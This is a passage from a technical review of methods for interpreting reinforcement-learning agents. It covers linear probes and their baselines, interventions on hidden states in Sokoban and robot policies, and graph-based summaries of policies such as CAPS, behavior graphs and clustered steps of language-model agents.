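The maps support the claim that the hidden layer distinguishes some phases of play that matter for future reward, which is weaker than the claim that the agent has an internal model of the game. One could test for such a model by predicting the next position from the hidden state and a proposed action, including actions the agent would not choose. These predictions should be more accurate than those made from the raw frames or from an untrained network.

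### What an untrained network already contains

The usual tool for finding out what a hidden state contains is a *linear probe*. It estimates a game quantity, such as the oxygen level, as a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat g(s)=u\cdot h(s)+c$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights $u$ and constant $c$ on some recorded states and test them on others. The probe avoids t-SNE's distortions. In the two-unit network, it can recover $y$ exactly, although $y$ is nearly invisible on a map. But it would recover $y$ just as well if neither action's value depended on $y$, so even a perfect probe is no evidence that the agent uses $y$ to choose actions.

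Nor does a good probe show that training put the information there. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, located 308 game variables in the emulator's memory across 22 games, then trained linear probes to predict them from various networks. One was a convolutional network with random weights, modelled on the early DQN's. The probes' F1 scores, which are 1 for perfect classification, show how much it already contained:

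| Game | Always guessing the most common value | Untrained network | Network trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Pong | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Space Invaders | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The untrained network did best on displays such as scores, lives and Seaquest's oxygen meter, averaging 0.58, and on a mixed group that includes Breakout's bricks, averaging 0.59. It averaged 0.19 on small objects such as balls and missiles, barely above the 0.14 for guessing. Oxygen and bricks are among the features that produce the most readable patterns in the Technion maps. A network could retain this information without learning anything about the game, so those patterns should be compared with results from an untrained network. Being able to read the ball's position from a trained network would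 be more convincing evidence of learning.

Raw pixels are another useful baseline. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two networks that predict future screens of Breakout and Pong. A probe on one of the networks recovered the Breakout paddle's position with an $R^2$ of 0.9994, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, but a probe on the raw pixels reached 0.9989. For the ball's horizontal position, the network probe reached 0.85, while the pixel probe scored below zero. Only the ball result therefore shows that the network made a position easier for a probe to recover than it was from the pixels.

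Probe results also depend on which states are used. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports ten cases in which probes looked better than they were on the agent's own play, because the agent visited some states far more often than others. Random play exposed the weakness. Similarly, if the agent in Seaquest usually picks up its diver at the same point in the game, a probe could seem to detect the diver when it is detecting the time.

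### Changing the hidden state

To show that a network uses information it contains, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws this distinction for a network that learned the board game Othello, where probes mainly support the claim that the network contains the board position, and interventions mainly support the claim that its moves depend on that position.

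Some interventions are unconvincing. Zhang pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. Larger pushes in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with a random direction. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which an edit should leave unrelated information intact and have a different effect from no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at something else.

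*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to this standard. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Like a DQN, the agent learned from reward without an explicit model of the game, but it also has a memory, which a DQN lacks. The memory stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers.

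The researchers probed these numbers for the agent's future moves. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better with the agent's memory than with the raw board. This test is more demanding than reading an oxygen bar because the screen does not show the agent's future moves.

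The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never step here" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. If the agent uses this information to plan, it should take the long route.

With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% with random vectors of similar length. In levels where it had to push a box the long way, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Results for the random vectors in the walking test varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some of them apparently also moved the agent off the short route. The box test is therefore a clearer comparison. In both tests, the edits produced a specific behaviour that the researchers had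 chosen beforehand and the agent would not have preferred.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a follow-up on Sokoban agents, reads the plans directly from individual channels of the network instead of using probes. It then examines the convolutional weights to work out how the network extends those plans. This begins to explain how the network calculates its plans, which goes further than showing that the information matters.

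### Robots that encode an instruction without following it

Other agents can contain information without using it to choose actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They used ten simulated scenes, each with six objects and a usual instruction to pick up a particular one. They left the scene unchanged but named a different object in the instruction, which was also visible and within reach.

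The policy π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and the original object in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%. Tests with real robots gave similar results, with π0.5 going for the new object 10.8% of the time and GR00T 4.2%. The policies had apparently learned which object goes with which scene.

Changing the object's name in the instruction rarely changed which object the robot picked up, yet linear probes could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the internal activations of both policies. This is less surprising given that the probes used the activations for the instruction's words, which include the object's name. The instruction did have some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate in this set of tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%.

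Jiang and colleagues also mapped the activations of π0.5 with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. Before the policy's final training on the robot tasks, the activations formed clusters by named object. Afterwards, the early-layer activations still clustered by object, while those in the middle layers grouped mostly by scene. The policy's behaviour showed that it did not choose objects by name, even though the probes could still detect the name in the middle layers. An analyst with only the early-layer map could therefore wrongly conclude that the policy chose by name, and one with only the middle-layer maps that it had lost the name. The shift towards scenes fits the robots' mistakes, but Jiang and colleagues note that they have not shown that the shift causes the mistakes.

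A network can also contain redundant information. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo, a small robot policy that sees the current and previous camera frames. A probe could partly recover the previous frame from the activations, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.40. After they removed what the current frame already revealed about the previous one, the highest $R^2$ was about 0.02.

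They then replaced the activations for the previous frame with those from a different episode and measured how much the action changed. Octo's actions are partly random, so they subtracted the change that appeared when they replaced the activations with themselves. The policy relied significantly more on the past only when they blacked out the current frame completely. Blurring it or covering part of it had no clear effect.

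The four frames in a DQN's input also overlap heavily, so a probe that predicts an earlier ball position may be relying mostly on the current one. The ball's velocity would be a better target, since the current frame alone does not show it.

How well steering works can also depend on the layer. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate agents that visit a series of coloured locations, in a grid world or with a simulated four-legged robot. In the grid world, probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the middle of the network through to its last layer. They also trained small controllers that modify the activations to steer the network towards a chosen subgoal, and these worked best near the middle. The last layer can therefore be a poor place to change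 a goal even when the goal is readable there. The DQN maps all come from the last hidden layer, so if an attempt to steer the agent there failed, earlier layers might still use the information.

### Testing the diver in Seaquest

For a DQN's last hidden layer, part of the test is simple arithmetic. An experimenter could take recorded Seaquest frames, paint a diver into the on-board display or remove one, and run both versions through the network. If $d$ is the resulting change in the hidden state, the gap between "up" and "down" changes by

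$$(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{down}})\cdot d$$

If $d$ is large but this product is close to zero, the hidden state encodes the diver but the network does not use that information for this choice. If adding a diver reverses the ranking of the two actions when the submarine is just below the surface and low on oxygen, the network does use it. Repeating the calculation for an edit of similar size elsewhere on the screen would show whether the diver affects the choice more than a comparable change in the pixels.

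The experimenter has to derive the direction of the change from the diver's effect on the hidden state. Pushing the hidden state far enough along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{down}}$ gives "up" a higher value than "down" in any DQN, even an untrained one, so it isn't evidence about divers. To steer the agent all the way to the surface, the experimenter would also have to repeat the edit at every decision, because a DQN computes a new hidden state from the latest frames each time.

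An experimenter should test whether the agent follows the rule "surface only with a diver" by changing the game itself, because the rule is about how the agent plays. Anand and colleagues located 18 Seaquest variables in the emulator's memory, which makes such changes practical. The agent could start in the bottom third of the screen, where it never went in the recorded games, or with four divers on board instead of its usual maximum of two. From each starting position, the experimenter would let it play on with low and high oxygen, with and without divers. If it surfaces completely only when it has a diver, even from these unfamiliar positions, the rule holds beyond the games on the map.

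## Later methods that summarize a policy as a graph of clusters

An SAMDP does not show which actions the agent takes inside a cluster, and a person still has to work out what each cluster means. It also cannot be tested by having it play the game, because it cannot play. Researchers have since worked on all of these problems, mostly with agents other than the DQN. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists only nine that approximate a trained policy with a graph. Another 17 use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

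### One map for several agents

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, along with software that makes t-SNE maps of a single agent's hidden states using the same settings as the Technion group. The hidden states of two DQNs cannot share a map, because each training run gives the 512 units different roles. To compare agents, the software therefore maps the console's memory, which has the same meaning whichever agent is playing.

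On a shared map of Seaquest, agents trained with A2C and ES, two very different algorithms, visited similar states. Ape-X, a strong variant of the DQN, visited states in another part of the map. Two checks that do not depend on t-SNE supported this result. Videos of the agents showed the same split, and an image classifier that had to identify the algorithm from a single frame often confused A2C with ES.

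A memory map shows where agents go, but it contains nothing from their networks. Distances in memory also measure only roughly how much two situations differ. If each bit counts as one coordinate, a counter going from 127 to 128 changes eight coordinates, while going from 128 to 129 changes only one.

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) built graphs from the Zoo's recordings. A separate network compressed the game frames, and an algorithm clustered the compressed frames by similarity and time. They point out that Zahavy and colleagues never tested their interface on users. In their pilot study, nine people without expertise in reinforcement learning watched an animation of play and picked the matching agent out of six. They did this once with the graphs and once with animations of complete games. Accuracy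 did not differ significantly between the two displays in any of the five games, but with nine answers per game and display, only a very large difference would have been significant.

### Nodes that predict actions

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) objected that the Technion maps required a person to group the states. They also wanted a graph that predicts what the agent will do. In their *abstract policy graph*, the agent takes the same action in every state of a node.

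Their algorithm first sorts recorded states by the agent's action. It then splits the groups by binary features, such as whether an item is present. The importance of a feature $f$ within a group is

$$I_f=(q_0-q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their shares of the group. The algorithm keeps splitting on the most important feature, ignoring the sign, until no importance exceeds a threshold.

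Suppose the threshold is 1 and a feature raises the value from 3 to 7. If half the states have the feature, its importance has magnitude 2 and the group splits. If only 1% have it, the magnitude is about 0.4 and the group doesn't split, although the feature still raises the value by 4 when it occurs. Two features can also each have an importance of zero even though together they determine the value. This can happen when the value is high if both are present or both are absent, and low otherwise.

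Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on an artificial factory task in which the agent makes items out of other items. With 15 kinds of item, the task has 32,768 states. They built each graph from a sample half as large as the set of non-terminal states and used it to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were always right when the task was deterministic. When chance decided which ingredients the agent used up, accuracy fell gradually as they predicted further ahead, so the Markov assumption seems to have done little harm.

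This test is more direct than the VMSE because it compares the graph with the agent's actions rather than its value estimates. But the factory task came with ready-made binary features, and the policies came from an exact calculation rather than a neural network. For an Atari game, someone would first have to program the features, as the Technion group did to colour its maps.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) built the nodes into the agent itself. Their agents were recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector from one decision to the next. They trained small networks to compress the memory vector and the features of the current frame into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the originals. They inserted these networks into the agent, so that all of its memory had to pass through the compressed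 code. If the agent then played worse, they trained it further to reproduce the original agent's action probabilities.

Eight such units allow 6,561 different codes, but only the codes that occur during play become nodes. The result is a *Moore machine*, in which each state has one action, and the state and the next observation together determine the next state. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically. In Pong, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough for perfect play.

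Having a machine play the game is a much stronger test than comparing values. The machines also showed, as an SAMDP cannot, that in some games the network made no meaningful use of its memory, while in others it ignored its observations and followed a fixed sequence of actions.

A follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), re-examines the same finite-state machines, and its method applies whether the policy was learned from reward or by imitation. A DQN, however, has no memory vector to compress. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) grants that the machines reveal patterns such as cycles, but objects that their states and observations are hard to interpret.

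### Sentences for clusters

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) labels each node with a sentence to explain what the node means. Its main example is Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The user first lists simple statements, such as "At the bottom" or "Moving left slowly", each of which is true or false in any state.

CAPS finds the nodes without these statements, by growing a decision tree that separates the recorded states, including their values and actions, from artificial points spread evenly over the same range. The branches that enclose many recorded states become the nodes. A node's sentence includes every statement that holds in more than a set share of its states. CAPS joins statements with "and" if they tend to be true together and with "or" otherwise. A sentence with several "or"s can cover so much that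 it gives the reader little information. For example, one node's sentence in a pole-balancing task allows the cart to be moving either left or right.

CAPS chooses the size of the graph using the sum of a value error, the unpredictability of the actions within each node, and a penalty for the number of nodes. The value error was inspired by the VMSE, but its published formula leaves out the immediate reward. If the agent earned 1 at every step with a discount of 0.99, every state would be worth 100, but the formula would estimate 99 even for a perfect graph.

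The penalty on nodes matters only if a person will read the graph. In *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Du and Zhao (2024) built models of driving agents for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in them. They recommend that a model have 10% to 30% as many states as the original data, which would mean at least 12,000 nodes for the DQN recordings.

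McCalmon and colleagues measured *fidelity* as the share of the agent's actions that the graph predicts correctly, over about 2,000 decisions in each of five tasks. In four of the five tasks, the fidelity of CAPS graphs was comparable to or higher than that of graphs made with the Technion's method and with Topin and Veloso's.

The CAPS study also tested the graphs on 120 online workers. Each worker saw a frame from Mountain Car, picked the node that matched it, was told the correct node and then predicted the car's next action. With CAPS, 70% of the responses were right on both questions, compared with 16% for the Technion-style graph and 3% for Topin and Veloso's. The paper's abstract gives 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 longest responses for each graph.

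The other two graphs had no sentences, so the sentences may explain most of the difference. Putting the same sentences on all three graphs would show whether the CAPS clusters are also better. McCalmon and colleagues also criticise the Technion method for depending on hand-crafted features. Reading the maps by hand does depend on them, but the method's automatic clustering used only the t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value. CAPS itself needs a person to write the statements.

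### Behavior graphs: from robot runs to outcomes

The closest successor to the SAMDP is *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, November 2026), a study of robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. When such a robot keeps failing, an engineer has to decide which demonstrations to collect next, and usually watches many videos to find out what goes wrong.

To build the graph, Bauer and colleagues record the output vectors of the part of the policy that processes the robot's observations. They average these vectors over a sliding time window, reduce them with UMAP and cluster them with K-means. Consecutive windows in the same cluster form one segment, so a long run becomes a short sequence of behaviours, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. The arrows between clusters show how often one behaviour followed another.

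The Technion group smoothed the agent's path only on the finished map. Bauer and colleagues smooth the vectors first, which gives UMAP less noisy data. Their K-means then assigns and averages the same smoothed points, so its usual guarantee of convergence applies. The robot policies have no value estimates like the DQN's, and the coordinates no longer include value.

The most useful addition is a pair of nodes for success and failure, and every run ends at one of them. The colour of each behaviour's node, from red to green, shows the share of runs through it that succeeded, and its size shows the number of visits. A large red node is a natural place to look for a problem, but it may not be the cause. Suppose 12 of 60 runs include a second attempt at a grasp, and 4 of the 12 succeed. The node would be reddish, but the robot tries again only after the first grasp has failed, so the second attempt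 may have rescued those four runs. Bauer and colleagues recommend looking at whole paths too, because the cause of a failure can lie several steps earlier.

A vision-language model captions each cluster using a grid of frames from several segments and a description of the graph, then revises its captions in a second pass. The grid avoids the blurring of moving objects in the Technion group's mean images. Bauer and colleagues do not measure how accurate the captions are, but a user can click on a node or an arrow to watch the corresponding videos.

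Like the SAMDP, a behavior graph assumes that the next behaviour depends only on the present one. Where this assumption may not hold, Bauer and colleagues suggest a *prefix tree*, in which each node represents the whole sequence of behaviours so far. For the two invented games that visited A, B, C and A, B, A, C, the tree has separate nodes for A at the start and A after B. The second node leads only to C, so the tree leaves out the path A, B, A, B, which the SAMDP allowed.

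The tree grows with the number of different sequences, and each branch is based on fewer runs. By default, the software hides branches that fewer than 2% of the runs followed. With 60 runs, this hides every branch that only one run followed, so a rare failure can be missing from the tree, as it can from an SAMDP.

### Easier to read, with similar decisions

Bauer and colleagues tested the graphs with 18 people on three real robot tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. For each task, participants studied 60 runs and chose which demonstrations the robot needed most. They used a behavior graph for one task, a video browser that showed six runs at a time for another, and whichever of the two tools they preferred for the third. The researchers had already collected 30 demonstrations for each possible choice and retrained the robot on them, so they could measure how good each choice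 was.

For the third task, 16 of the 18 participants chose the graph. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated time pressure 26 points lower and effort 23 points lower with the graph than with the videos. These ratings do not measure how much time people saved.

The graph did not reliably change the quality of participants' decisions. On average, participants with the graph chose demonstrations that led to a success rate 0.9 percentage points further below the best option, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points closer to 8.5 points further away. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the graph loses a negligible amount of information, but the interval is wide enough to include a noticeable loss. The cooking task was unlikely to reveal such a loss because none of its options improved the robot significantly.

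The graph also gave participants access to the videos, sorted by behaviour, so some of the benefit may come from the sorting alone. A third group with sorted videos but no arrows would show how much the graph itself contributes.

### Estimating progress

A behavior graph can also estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. Each behavior's share of the total progress is the average fraction of a successful run that it takes up, and progress rises evenly during the behavior. If reaching takes 20% of a typical run and lifting takes the next 30%, a robot halfway through lifting has completed $0.2+0.5\times0.3=35\%$ of the task.

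Across 43 sets of simulated and real runs, the estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the true order of events. The best competing method, a small neural network trained on the same policy vectors, reached 0.769. The average error fell from 0.155 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 is the whole task.

The test favours the graph somewhat, because Bauer and colleagues define true progress as the share of time elapsed in a successful run. Anyone with a clock and the run's end time could therefore score perfectly. The graph method uses part of this information, since it needs each segment's end time to place a moment within the segment. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need changes to work while a robot is still moving.

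The graph has no such advantage in predicting failure. They also used the final progress estimate to separate successes from failures and measured the result by AUC, the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one. The graph reached 0.802, about the same as the small network, which doesn't use clusters and reached 0.804. Robometer, a large model for judging robot runs, reached 0.824. Nobody compared the Technion group's eject button with a simple predictor that doesn't use clusters.

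### Is the reduction step necessary?

Bauer and colleagues also tested which vectors to cluster and whether to reduce them first. As a stand-in for the true boundaries between subtasks, they used the moments when the robot's gripper opened or closed. A segment counted as correct if its overlap with a true segment was at least 75% of the time the two covered together. The F1 scores, averaged over the three tasks, have wide spreads:

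| Vectors | No reduction | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy | 0.264 ± 0.108 | 0.254 ± 0.121 | 0.160 ± 0.031 |
| From the robot's position sensors | 0.093 ± 0.075 | 0.120 ± 0.121 | 0.182 ± 0.022 |
| From DINOv3, a general image model | 0.088 ± 0.030 | 0.082 ± 0.023 | 0.169 ± 0.086 |

The policy's own vectors had the best average, 0.226, compared with 0.132 for the sensors and 0.113 for the image model. This somewhat supports the Technion group's decision to cluster the agent's hidden states instead of screen images, but it isn't evidence that the policy uses every distinction in those vectors.

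No reduction method was clearly best. UMAP had the lowest score with the policy vectors but the highest with the other two, and scores varied too much across only three tasks to rank the methods. All nine scores are low, partly because the overlap rule is strict and partly because the gripper is an imperfect guide to the subtasks. For example, sliding a tray is a separate subtask even if the gripper never closes.

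Bauer and colleagues kept UMAP because they found its graphs the easiest to read. The Technion group had similarly kept t-SNE partly because they liked the results. Clustering may not require dimensionality reduction, and skipping it would avoid the distortions that t-SNE introduces.

### Regions with a rule for playing

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the policy with a simpler one that can still play. It divides the possible states into regions around a set of points, assigning each state to its nearest point. In each region, a linear rule computes the action as a weighted sum of the state's variables. One can follow the agent from region to region, although there are no arrows between them.

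The algorithm starts with one region and fits the region's rule to the original agent's actions. The agent's *critic*, a network that estimates the value of an action, then evaluates the rule's actions. Where those actions have low values, the algorithm uses K-means to place new points, and the process repeats.

A low value doesn't always mean that a rule is bad. A spacecraft about to crash gets a low value whatever it does, and a poor action in a safe position can still get a high one. Subtracting the value of the rule's action from the value of the original agent's action would show where the rule does harm.

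Even so, the method needed far fewer regions than a version that placed new points at random:

| Task | Original agent's return | Critic version: return | Critic version: regions | Random version: return | Random version: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
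| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The numbers are averages over 20 runs. The rules' return was close to the original agent's in the first three tasks but more than a quarter lower with the walker. A list of 117 rules is also hard to read.

In a version of Mountain Car with three regions, the rules are easy to follow. Near the bottom of the valley, the force on the car is $-1.846x+39.945v-1.567$, where $x$ is its position and $v$ its velocity. At $x=-0.573$, the force is about −0.51 for a car at rest, which pushes it left, and +0.69 for a car moving right at 0.03. The rule thus specifies when the car is pushed left or right within this region, which an SAMDP would show as a single cluster.

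All four tasks describe the state with a few named variables, such as position and speed. A weighted sum of 84-by-84-pixel screens, or of a DQN's 512 activations, would be much harder to interpret.

### Steps of language-model agents

The October 2026 paper *Divergent Paths* applies the same idea to agents that use language models to carry out tasks through text and software tools. Each state is a cluster of similar steps, and each step combines the agent's action with the response it received. A separate text encoder turns both into vectors, which the researchers cluster without first reducing them to a map. Each task has its own clusters, built from up to 50 attempts.

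They then tested how well the clusters predict success on three benchmarks with three language models. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on about 33 attempts and tested it on the rest. The classifier used only which clusters an attempt visited and how often, and its AUCs ranged from 0.688 to 0.919.

Adding pairs of successive clusters, which correspond to the arrows in a graph, improved the result in only three of the nine combinations and made it worse in five. The classifier may have had too few attempts to learn from to use the extra detail. Nobody has tried this on the SAMDP, whose eject button relied entirely on transitions.

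The clusters also had no clear advantage over the vectors they came from. In five of the nine combinations, a classifier that used the average of all step vectors in an attempt beat the best cluster-based classifier. In seven, a network trained across many tasks on the unclustered vectors gave the best result. The researchers used this network, without clusters, to stop attempts early during training.

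### Kept and replaced since 2016

Behavior graphs still follow the Technion method of taking vectors from inside the agent, smoothing them over time, clustering them with K-means and counting the transitions between clusters. The number of clusters is still chosen for readability, and Bauer and colleagues say it depends largely on how much detail the user wants.

The DQN's value estimate is no longer central in later methods. The Technion group used it as a clustering coordinate and as the standard for judging the finished graph. Later researchers check whether a summary predicts the agent's actions, whether it can be used to play the game, or whether people make good decisions with it. Later methods also drop the skills. Each skill in the SAMDP had a length and a reward, so the group could calculate what a route was worth. An arrow in a behavior graph has only a probability, which is enough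 to find common failures but not to plan.

Some later methods build clusters from data other than the agent's internal vectors, because those vectors make it hard to compare agents. The Atari Zoo's memory maps and the text encoder for language-model agents both place different agents in a common space. Captions now replace part of the analyst's work of naming clusters, and some researchers no longer use clusters. For example, SySLLM, a system by Ben-Porat, Amir and their co-authors, converts an agent's trajectories into structured text and uses a language model to summarize the agent's goals and strategy.
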